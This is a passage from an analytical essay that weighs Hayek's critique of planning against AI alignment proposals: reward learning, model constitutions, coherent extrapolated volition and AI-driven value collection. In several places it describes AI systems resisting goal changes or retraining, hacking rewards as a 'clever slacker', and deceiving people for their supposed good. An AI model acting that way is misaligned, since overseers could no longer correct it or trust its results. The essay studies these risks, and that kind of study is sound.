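A weak optimiser that moved only 5 units would do almost no harm, and its designer might conclude that her list was fine. Neth cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found something similar in reinforcement learning experiments with a simplified reward model. True performance rose with the measured score for a while, then fell as optimisation continued.

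Marklund and colleagues make this dependence on ability their main point. They prove that, under certain conditions, highly capable agents with fixed consequentialist objectives tend to cause catastrophe, while agents of limited ability can do a lot of good with the same objectives. Consequentialist objectives here are those that score outcomes and not the actions that led to them. An untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit it, and people could live with almost none of the arrangements it might choose. The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and truly maximises its objective, and it is uncertain how closely real systems will resemble that.

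A strong optimiser may also make the omission of the courts permanent, since it has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to stop anyone from changing its goal. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to reach a point at which its values would freeze forever.

Designers can avoid this only by changing the objective while they still can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how that might work. At regular intervals, the designer gives the AI a new list of the attributes that people currently care about most, relative to the resources they require, and the AI works on that list for a short time. People's utility is guaranteed to rise as long as the AI wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the updates. If the AI also leaves unlisted attributes alone, and each new list combines the attributes that matter most with those that matter least, the process converges on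 the best possible state.

The designer in this scheme needs to know a great deal. Neth objects that the designer has to measure every attribute, including the ones she originally left out because she couldn't measure them. Hayek made much the same complaint about planners. Neth suggests, more modestly, that people could let the AI pursue an imperfect objective, watch whether things are getting better or worse, and stop it when they get worse. This works only if they notice the harm in time and the AI lets them stop it.

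### Values learned from choices

Developers of chatbots mostly don't write reward functions by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a human rater will choose. In a common version the model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

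P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A is one point ahead, it is about 73 per cent.

Reward learning addresses part of Hayek's critique. Raters don't have to explain their choices, so the reward model can pick up values they could not have put into words. But the designers have still fixed the form that values take, because each answer gets one number on one scale and any two answers can be compared. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that raters generally have to choose one answer and cannot say that the two are incomparable. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) mentions justice and mercy as virtues that people may be unable to rank against each other.

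Suppose half the raters choose an answer that favours justice and half choose one that favours mercy. The model will give the two answers equal scores, just as if the raters saw no difference between them. The designers committed themselves to treating justice and mercy as interchangeable when they chose the formula, though nobody wrote this down. In this sense reward learning is a partial specification, in which the designers fix the form in advance and the raters supply the content.

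The content of a reward can also be wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a "clever slacker", a language model that takes the easiest route to a high score because its training reward leaves out something the designers wanted. Raters may also reward steps that are only means to a goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can earn a large reward M by reaching its final goal, but must then spend a long time back in an ordinary state before it can earn more. If the learned reward also gives M/20 for being at a useful step along the way, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying at that step and never reaching the goal. Hayek thought that sorting means from ends was one of the proper jobs of reason, but a rater can choose the better of two answers without doing it.

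### What the field assumes about values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what alignment researchers take values to be. The team started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them, and kept 94 from 2016 to 2024 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Two team members read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

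| What the papers assume or leave out | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use some form of utility maximisation | 87% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Do not define or describe values | 79% |
| Treat values as static | 53% |

Nine papers in ten also did not specify whose values they meant. This evidence suggests that most of the field treats values as preferences that somebody can collect, measure and put on one scale, which is the view Hayek criticizes.

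Three of the four starting papers are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, so it is not surprising that most papers citing them use preferences. A paper can also use utility maximisation as a training method without holding that human values are a utility function, though Smart and colleagues argue that the method commits its users to something like that belief. Two readers gave the same answer 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 51 per cent on whether it treated them as static. The paper reports an average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the figures it lists for 15 questions average about 70. The 53 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the field ignores the foresight premise, but there is much better evidence that it relies on preferences and a single scale.

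### Documents that people revise and interpret

Developers have meanwhile moved towards written documents. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly since publishing it in 2024. Among other things, the document sets out whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its early list of principles for Claude with a much longer constitution, which explains the company's reasons at length, relies on the model's judgement in most cases, and sets only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic expects to revise it.

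These documents are very different from a list of ten commandments. Their designers expect to change them, so Hayek's charge does not apply, at least until a model can prevent its own retraining.

Lawyers and economists know that no contract covers every situation, because foreseeing and providing for them all would cost too much. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose incomplete contracts as a model for the alignment problem. Such contracts work tolerably well among people because courts, customs and common sense fill the gaps. If a contract requires a builder to deliver bricks "promptly" and a flood closes the road, nobody needs a clause about floods to understand that the delivery may be late.

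An AI can fill gaps in this way only if it has something like common sense, which Yudkowsky assumed in 2004 that it would lack. Language models have weakened that assumption. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A model given the instruction "be honest" in a constitution has already been trained on countless novels, sermons and arguments that use the phrase, so it is unlikely to interpret it in a bizarre sense. The constitution can be short because the model already contains most of what it depends on, but the designers did not write that part and cannot check it by rereading the document.

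Judgement does not remove specification altogether. Anthropic still decides which values come first when they conflict, and trains the model on examples of the judgement it wants. Marklund and colleagues include rewards derived from a constitution in their result, so a carefully worded document is no protection if developers turn it into a fixed score for outcomes and a very capable system maximises that score. The absolute prohibitions are also specified in advance, but Hayek might object to them least. He thought that the rules of a free society were mostly prohibitions, and someone who forbids an act does not have to value every possible outcome.

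## Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which programmers would give an AI a procedure, rather than a list of values, for working out what humanity would want under better conditions and then acting on the answer. CEV is a plan for what to do with an AI once two other problems are solved, and in his 2004 paper he ranks choosing such a plan between them in difficulty. The easier problem is keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, which he considered fairly straightforward in theory. The harder one is giving an AI any goal that doesn't lead it to wipe out the human species.

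### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what went wrong when Fred asked for box A. One is that Fred would be happier with box B, and another is that he would later wish he had chosen it. A third is that he wanted the diamond and asked for box A only because he guessed wrong. A fourth is that he would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. All four accounts favor box B here, but they could give different answers in other cases. A drug that made Fred delighted with an empty box would remove the disappointment and the regret, but he would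 still have chosen box B if he had known the facts. CEV builds mainly on what Fred would choose if he knew more.

Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a superintelligent AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and different courses of education might lead him to different answers. By then, he might have become someone today's Fred wouldn't recognise. But today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

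Yudkowsky calls the process that extrapolates Fred's volition a dynamic. It combines a model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, with whatever else the AI knows, and estimates what Fred would want. Yudkowsky describes how it does this only as "something complicated". He also warns that calling a program a volition-extrapolating dynamic doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates Fred's volition, since a program with that name could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpret the waving of the leaves.

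Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other this way. He thought that if Fred had heard the argument and still disagreed, his friends should accept his decision, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to run other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, and Hayek would surely have agreed. But a genie that always deferred to Fred would grant him a fatal wish, so Yudkowsky thought a very powerful AI needed different precautions from those a friend needs.

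### The clauses of the definition

CEV is what humanity would wish for under several conditions, which Yudkowsky admitted he had phrased poetically. The condition that we "knew more" covers cases like Fred's, who wants a diamond but chooses the wrong box because he doesn't know which one holds it. The condition that we "thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

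A further condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is that he hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. This condition is much more powerful than knowing more, because it can remove one of Fred's ends, whereas learning where the diamond is only changes how he pursues an existing end.

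The condition that we "had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model people who talk to and influence one another. Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate who someone would become alone in a padded cell. He wanted the model to be realistic and hoped it would include the social pressures that make people nicer. The AI might leave out other influences, such as the most appealing trash television.

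Two more conditions apply the procedure to itself. The AI should extrapolate people as they would wish, counting only the desires they would want it to count. It should also interpret the result as they would wish, which allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky later reduced the changes made to each individual to knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and having greater self-knowledge and self-control. He did this on Arbital, a website where he and others explained ideas in AI alignment. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds a restriction on the arguments. Some patterns of rotating spirals might change a person's mind by in effect hacking the brain, so the procedure has to separate valid arguments from manipulation, using standards that people would themselves endorse. Hayek would probably have asked where people got those standards,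 which they mostly inherited.

### Spread, muddle and distance

The remaining conditions in the definition are that the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and that our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". These conditions deal with uncertainty and disagreement, for which Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures.

Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and no better prediction is possible, your volition has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. A man who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't, has a muddled volition about bananas. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to him as he is now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. His wish to spare Steve is at medium distance, because it might take a lot of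 argument before it seemed obvious to him. At long distance, a person would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

These measures determine how much the AI may do. Where the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. Where people disagree, the AI should consider how many people are on each side, how strongly they feel and how settled their views are. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

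Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing how many people share a wish against how strongly they hold it. If a group's weight were its numbers multiplied by the strength of its wish, 10 people would need to feel more than six times as strongly as 60 people to outweigh them. Somebody has to decide how to measure strength and how much agreement is enough. If the required level of agreement is too high, a few people who think death is good for us could block a cure for ageing, and if it is too low, a large majority could agree to harm a small minority.

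Yudkowsky said that agreement to prevent something should be easier to reach than agreement to bring something about, and that distance, muddle and spread should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grow too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

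### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky regarded CEV as an initial dynamic, a starting procedure that programmers write and that may then replace itself. Once it works well enough, the AI uses it to work out what procedure people would prefer, or more generally to "write a piece of code that humanity wants to run". The result might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a legislature, or something that doesn't resemble an AI at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get the procedure exactly right, but it must work well enough to answer very complicated questions. He also wanted it to start from the volition of humanity as a whole because, as he told a libertarian critic, a collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one but not the reverse.

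He contrasted this starting point with a "Nice Place to Live", a world that people might want to inhabit permanently. There, he suggested, humanity's volition should choose a small set of background rules that work like laws of nature, instead of arranging every detail of people's lives. They should be few enough for people to learn and predictable enough for people to plan around. One of the present rules is that people grow old, weaken and die, which he hoped to see changed.

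This is the most Hayekian idea in the paper, but Hayek's rules evolved gradually and were partly unspoken, while a superintelligent AI would install Yudkowsky's rules all at once.

But Yudkowsky kept the background rules out of the initial dynamic. He considered them guesses that would complicate the code and be hard to remove once programmers had built them in. He also thought a good enough procedure should come up with them anyway if people want them. So nothing in CEV ensures that the AI will leave people room to run their own lives.

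Two days after he started, Yudkowsky also reclassified the rules about coherence and influence, including the one that makes a "no" easier than a "yes". He now thought they belonged mainly to the Nice Place to Live, because in the initial dynamic they might make it too hard to get enough agreement to move on from the programmers' first attempt. This weakens one of the best features of the proposal, since a strong enough agreement might then remove its caution. He immediately declared the essay obsolete. Some readers thought he had given up CEV, but he meant that he had confused the two purposes, and he went on defending the idea.

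### The Last Judge

The programmers might want to look at the result before starting a procedure they cannot undo. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help as much as it seems. He imagined Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had overruled the states on whether black people counted as people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky thought something about a good future was bound to shock people in the present, and asked whether people in the past should have a veto.

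But a procedure that nobody checks may be broken. As a compromise, Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He held that the programmers must not adjust a running CEV, since that would amount to taking over the world, but that they may stop it.

An off switch still gives the programmers some control over the outcome if they can keep trying again. Choosing among three procedures gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and Yudkowsky thought that three tries should be the limit. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which he and others last updated in August 2023, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such a procedure, look at the result, and reject it because it contains too few glorious deaths in battle. But if they don't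 look, a mistake in their code might turn their world into paperclips. The page suggests putting the person who judges the result in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing but the answer.

The judge might have to reject an outcome even if the extrapolation contains no mistake. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people care about others in the way he hoped. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. In 2004 he refused to rule this out in advance, because programmers who adjust the procedure until they like the answer have abandoned it.

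The Arbital page describes a more elaborate check. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition, then extrapolates that of only the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated volition can accept or reject the first result but not amend it. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors' volition rejects the second result too, the AI shuts down. This protects against a cruel majority by giving a veto to a small group, whose members might also have faults.

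### CEV and the four premises

CEV answers part of the collection premise. Fred doesn't need to put his values into words, because the AI would work from a model of his mind, which would include the rules he follows without noticing. But values are still scattered among billions of people, and the AI has to gather them. Hayek said that no single mind had all the data, but an AI with the detailed model of each individual that Yudkowsky pictured would come close.

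He also allowed a much cruder version. If all people want from CEV is what he called emergency first aid, the AI may only need to find measures that would satisfy most of the likely possibilities, without working out what is best for anyone. It can know that people don't want to starve without knowing what sort of bread each person likes. So the collection premise counts against CEV mainly to the extent that CEV aims at more than first aid.

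CEV handles the foresight premise much better than a list does, because it leaves open what people have not yet decided. However, the condition that people had "grown up farther together" requires the AI to work out what they would come to value by living together before they have done so. Yudkowsky admitted that social interaction is probably too complex to predict, but thought individual volition was no easier. He therefore spoke only of predictable wishes, and relied on measuring spread to show where prediction fails. Measuring spread works for a choice between known alternatives, such as living in one city or another. It is less clear how the AI would measure its uncertainty about a value that nobody, including the AI, has thought of.

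CEV holds up best against the standpoint premise. Asked how it would know which wishes were wisest, Yudkowsky replied that it could only begin from people's present judgement of wisdom, and that they could keep improving that definition as they learned more. The process has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", without help from a higher standpoint. This is similar to Hayek's immanent criticism. But the critic Hayek describes holds most of the tradition fixed and waits to see how one change works out before making the next. In CEV the AI can run through any number of rounds without anyone living with the intermediate results, until perhaps nothing of the original remains.

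The deference premise fares worst. CEV gives an inherited rule only the weight that people would give it after extrapolation. An AI that knew all of a rule's benefits would presumably keep a useful one. But Hayek worried about rules whose benefits nobody has identified, and a model of people who had seen through their customs might discard such a rule along with the superstitions. Yudkowsky mentions abandoning private property as one of the surprises a good future might contain. Hayek considered private property one of the most important inherited rules, and one whose benefits people understood least.

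Whichever premise is at issue, one system still computes an answer for everyone and acts on it. A judge who misreads the common law harms the parties to a case, and other judges may notice, but a mistake in the model of humanity would affect everyone at once. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would eventually give way to direct voting, once people knew enough for their decisions to match their volitions, and that humanity would never hand over its future to "an external god". Until then, people would depend on the AI's estimate of when they are ready.

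### Bostrom and the problem of adding people up

Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where CEV is one example of indirect normativity, his name for the use of indirect targets. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* gives an example of such a target, which is whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), lists indirect normativity as one of Bostrom's four ways of giving an AI acceptable motives. The others are writing the motives directly, limiting the AI's ambitions, and increasing the intelligence of a mind that already has good motives. Bostrom thought it was hopeless to write a complete goal by hand for a superintelligence that would act on its own.

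Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it discover what that is. According to a reader's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), the AI would fall back on CEV or shut itself down if it found no suitable moral truths. Yudkowsky thought CEV already covered the possibility of moral truth, because extrapolation would find any moral argument that would convince every open-minded person. The two proposals differ only if there is a moral truth that people would reject even after extrapolation. An AI that imposed such a truth would be judging human values entirely from outside, and so would conflict with the standpoint premise much more sharply than CEV does.

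CEV also needs a rule for combining different people's volitions. Arbital draws on Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he devised for someone unsure which ethical theory is correct. Each theory has a delegate, who can use most of a limited stock of influence on the questions that matter most to that theory. In CEV, a small group strongly opposed to animal cruelty could use its influence this way to prevent it, because most people would gain little from the cruelty.

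In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Delegates who bargain need to know what happens if they fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version a random delegate becomes dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, hell −100 and getting nothing 0, then an ordinary person who faces the random dictator can expect

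0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

She would be better off accepting nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand the entire future in return for not carrying out their wish. The feature that protects kind minorities also rewards the cruellest minority. Yudkowsky wrote that anybody who couldn't reliably spot this, possibly including himself, wasn't clever enough to implement CEV. This supports Hayek's doubts about design, since a rule that looked fair to very able people turned out to allow a disaster. But Cederborg found the flaw by argument, and designers can choose a different baseline.

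People also disagree about whom to include. Arbital proposes every living human, because this is a simple group that people could agree on in advance. A critical commenter on the page lists alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived, and points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. One participant in *Superintelligence 23*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, argued that each person's rational goal is to shrink the circle to the smallest group that includes himself.

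Yudkowsky has also become more cautious about when to use CEV. Arbital recommends it for a second advanced AI at the earliest, after a first one has carried out some limited task that removes the immediate danger. CEV would give an AI an open-ended task, and even terms such as "know more" depend on values that somebody would have to teach it. Rival groups could still agree in advance on CEV as the next step. The page compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but could agree to give an AI the rules of scientific evidence. The comparison is generous to CEV because both physicists are measuring the same electron, whereas the page concedes that different people probably don't have quite the same moral question in mind.

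### Would the wishes converge?

The most persistent criticism of CEV is that people who knew more and thought longer would still disagree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that much work on alignment, including CEV, relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", under which rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at a single ethics. They propose doing without this axiom, and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

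As evidence, Leibo and colleagues point to the many disagreements that persist despite more education, more information and more time to think. Christians believe in an individual soul and Buddhists deny that there is one. Some cultures think a fair division is an equal one, while others reward effort or uphold rank. Leibo and colleagues argue that people with such differences live together thanks to courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which don't require them to agree. They grant that careful versions of CEV respond to uncertainty about the answer with caution. But they object that CEV still treats an imagined state of agreement as more correct than what people now want, and treats the disagreements as noise to filter out.

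Yudkowsky never accepted the axiom in that form. In 2004 he thought it unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality existed. Arbital rejects the idea that a valid moral argument must persuade every rational agent, since an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would go on making them without any error in its reasoning. In a remark on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of people's extrapolated wishes and leave the other avenues open. The wishes don't all have to agree. If people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with the toppings.

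CEV therefore needs only the weaker assumption that people would agree about enough to make it worth running. Yudkowsky expected this partly because some disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also argued that hatreds cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. This last argument is weak because several large groups can hate the same small one, and then their hatreds add up too.

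The evidence on persistent disagreement doesn't settle whether people would agree under CEV's conditions. The people in these studies had somewhat more information or schooling than others, far less than CEV imagines, and nobody can observe a population that knew everything an AI knew. For the same reason, the case for agreement rests on intuition. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and others called the CEV framing not very useful and denied that people build their ethics on a shared human core. Their 2025 paper accepts that all cultures share some "thin" moral principles, but adds that people cannot tell from inside their own culture which ones these are. An AI comparing billions of minds might be able to identify them, which would give CEV something to act on.

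Disagreement among experts is similarly inconclusive. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that there is currently no list of values that all moral philosophers, moral psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists would accept, but adds that this doesn't show that there are no real values. The disagreement is a good objection to training an AI on somebody's list as though humanity had endorsed it, but a much weaker objection to a procedure designed on the assumption that present opinions are wrong.

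Better understanding can also help people agree without making them want the same things. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that under broad conditions a rational agent can expect to gain from refining its values if the effort required is reasonable, and that doing so can turn a zero-sum conflict into one where both sides can gain. Suppose two sisters want to inherit the same house. If one discovers that she cares only about the garden, and the other that she cares only about having somewhere to live, they can share it. They still want different things, and they need a bargain more than a common volition. The theorem doesn't show that an AI could make these discoveries for them.

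If CEV finds little agreement, the AI will do little. That is acceptable if CEV is meant as emergency first aid, but disappointing to anyone who wants it to settle what humanity should become. Such a result also tempts designers to look for a version that gives more answers. Yudkowsky was willing to try several definitions of what humanity "wants" until one produced a coherent result, provided that he tried only a few and a Last Judge checked the outcome. Arbital later warned that if a project made a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

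Two recent papers give up on extrapolating people's final values. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so an AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would endorse some kindly deception. The paper proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals requires them, and would leave the rest to a plurality of values. Yudkowsky would object that the programmers might have chosen the wrong minimum, though this one is short enough for people to argue about every item. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. Its target is the messy collection of people already pursuing different goals, and it assumes the target will change as they do.

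## Can what people value be collected in one place?

Coherent extrapolated volition needs an AI that knows what billions of people care about, and a final list of values needs designers who know the same thing. According to the collection premise, nobody can know this, because what people value is scattered among them and partly unspoken. The premise adapts Hayek's 1945 argument about economic planning, an argument that some economists now think AI has undermined.

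### Tin and half-empty ships

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might hold most scientific knowledge. He was interested in a more ordinary kind, the knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". An estate agent knows which flats are free this week. A shipper earns his living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and others can use it only if the person who has it makes or helps make the decisions that depend on it.

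Nobody has to gather such knowledge for other people to benefit from it. When a shortage raises the price of tin, a canning factory buys more of some substitute, so the price of the substitute rises too and its users also economise. Almost none of them know the original cause. Hayek thought a price condenses everything a buyer needs to know about other people's circumstances into one number. Statistics could not do the same for a planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. In the totals, for example, coal stranded across a flooded river from a furnace looks the same as coal beside it.

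The essay offers some support for extending the argument from facts to values. Hayek asserted, without argument, that resources serve ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know" and that the same problem arises with language and most of our cultural inheritance.

### Three obstacles

Suppose a town council wants to run a road through an old cemetery and asks an AI to find out what the residents care about. Three things could go wrong.

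There might be too much to compute, since 50,000 residents have views about graves, noise, money and journey times, and each view may depend on the others. Some residents might be unable to put what they value into words. A widow may be certain that moving her husband's grave would be wrong, but be unable to explain why or say whether moving the headstone with it would help. Some residents might also have no reason to reveal what they value. A commuter who thinks the council is counting complaints may say that his present journey is unbearable when it is only dull.

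Economists who argued with Hayek in the 1930s concentrated on computation. "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) puts more weight on knowledge that nobody can pass on in statistical form, and on how fast circumstances change. It contains little about dishonesty, which later economists studied as the problem of a principal who cannot see what his agent knows. Computation, knowledge that cannot be passed on, and dishonesty need separate answers, because a faster computer would help with the first but would not make people honest.

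### What prices leave out

All three obstacles apply to values at least as much as to tin. Prices overcome them tolerably well for tin, because its users will give up some of it for money, but not for values. A family that would refuse any sum for a grave never makes a sale, so no price reflects how much the grave matters to them. A man who promised to look after his brother's children can't sell the duty to somebody who would enjoy it more. Prices also weigh each wish by the money behind it, which few people would accept as a measure of what is sacred.

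This makes values harder to collect, but it also weakens Hayek's case against trying. He argued that a planner would use people's knowledge less well than a market does, but there is no market in values. Societies instead combine people's values through custom, conversation, courts and elections, slowly and with many mistakes. An AI that collected people's values badly might still do better than an election in which each voter answers one question every few years.

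*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) examines the missing price in firms that write software. In one example, an insurance company builds a system to score its customers' risk. A data engineer knows that the system converts each address into neighbourhood data that closely track race and income. The actuaries know that the scores will set the price of health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many places forbid insurers to use race, and that the law on stand-ins for race is unclear. The marketing department knows that the company advertises its fairness, and the managers want to avoid such stand-ins. Nobody in the company sees that it is about to discriminate, although together they know enough to see it.

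If the system were merely expensive, the cost would show up in somebody's budget, but Gogoll points out that nothing similar registers an ethical problem until the harm has happened. Asking staff to report anything unethical doesn't help much, because the engineer would need to know what the lawyers and actuaries know before she could recognise what to report. He adds that engineers learn to see such a step as a way to improve predictions, so they may never consider its moral side. When one of them does raise it, managers may discount her view as outside her job. In his invented example, a decision raises ten ethical issues, the staff are in a position to see six, they recognise three, and the company acts on one. He thinks better incentives would not be enough, since the knowledge can fail to reach the people who need it even when the engineer is willing to speak and the manager is willing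 to listen.

In this example, though, people in different departments know different facts, and everyone in the company might still agree that racial discrimination is wrong. Gogoll's argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the collection premise, namely that no one person has the facts needed to apply values that everyone may share. An AI that could read the code, the contracts and the advertisements would probably put these facts together more easily than five departments do.

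### From Lange's computer to Walmart

The Polish economist Oskar Lange was one of Hayek's main opponents in the 1930s. He argued that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that if he were starting again he would simply ask Hayek "so what's the trouble?", since planners could put the equations that describe the economy into a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He now regarded the market as an old and rather slow computing device.

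Lange conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer. The bigger limitation is that a computer can solve his equations only if it is given how much people want of each good at each price. Lange was content to leave consumer goods to the market, where shoppers would show what they wanted, and said that the market would have to confirm whatever the computer forecast. For long-term plans, he expected planners to choose what the computer should maximise, such as the growth of national income.

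Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make a more ambitious reply, because they also claim that AI can capture what people know but can't articulate. In their example, a shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now work this out at its headquarters from detailed sales records. They argue more generally that AI learns skills from recordings of experts at work, turning knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into something a company can store and copy.

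They support this with a model of a headquarters and N local managers, each of whom runs something like a café. Directing the cafés together multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. A manager working alone can achieve a fraction α of the return she would get with the headquarters' help. The headquarters has the capacity to process information about only K of the cafés. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to produce more when

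λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, if the headquarters can process the knowledge from five of them, coordination has to multiply returns by about 2.5 before central ownership is sure to do better than local ownership. If AI allows it to process the knowledge from all ten, the figure falls to about 1.24. But if the managers' knowledge stays in their heads, local ownership does better in the model, as Hayek concluded.

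In the model, everyone agrees that the cafés exist to produce a larger surplus. It shows when a headquarters should run cafés, but has no bearing on how an AI would find out what people want from their lives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may never learn human preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones, though they expect the gap to shrink. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb adds that headquarters already holds much unspoken knowledge. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, while its branches mostly follow a manual. AI could give that knowledge to the branches and make them more independent. He also doubts that such a model can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

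Still, Lange was right about computation, at least for gathering values. Two hours of speech is perhaps 18,000 words, or about 100 kilobytes of text, so two-hour interviews with everyone alive would take up about 800 terabytes. A modest data centre could store that easily. Reading it all would take a lot of computation, but a very capable system could do it. This estimate doesn't show how much of what people value the interviews would capture.

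### Learning what nobody can say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from an organisation that trains and funds technologists, uses this idea to argue against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. For example, a bank manager meets a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but she experiences these as one impression and couldn't list them.

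A planner might answer that a model trained on enough video could learn to respond to the same cues. Polanyi thought that no amount of studying the theory of cars could replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a matter of seeing and moving, while the bank manager is interpreting another person and risking her own reputation. It adds that somebody has to decide what to record. The data might include the words and the outcome of the loan but leave out the handshake and the pauses. The system then relies on the judgement of whoever chose the data, although it was supposed to replace that judgement.

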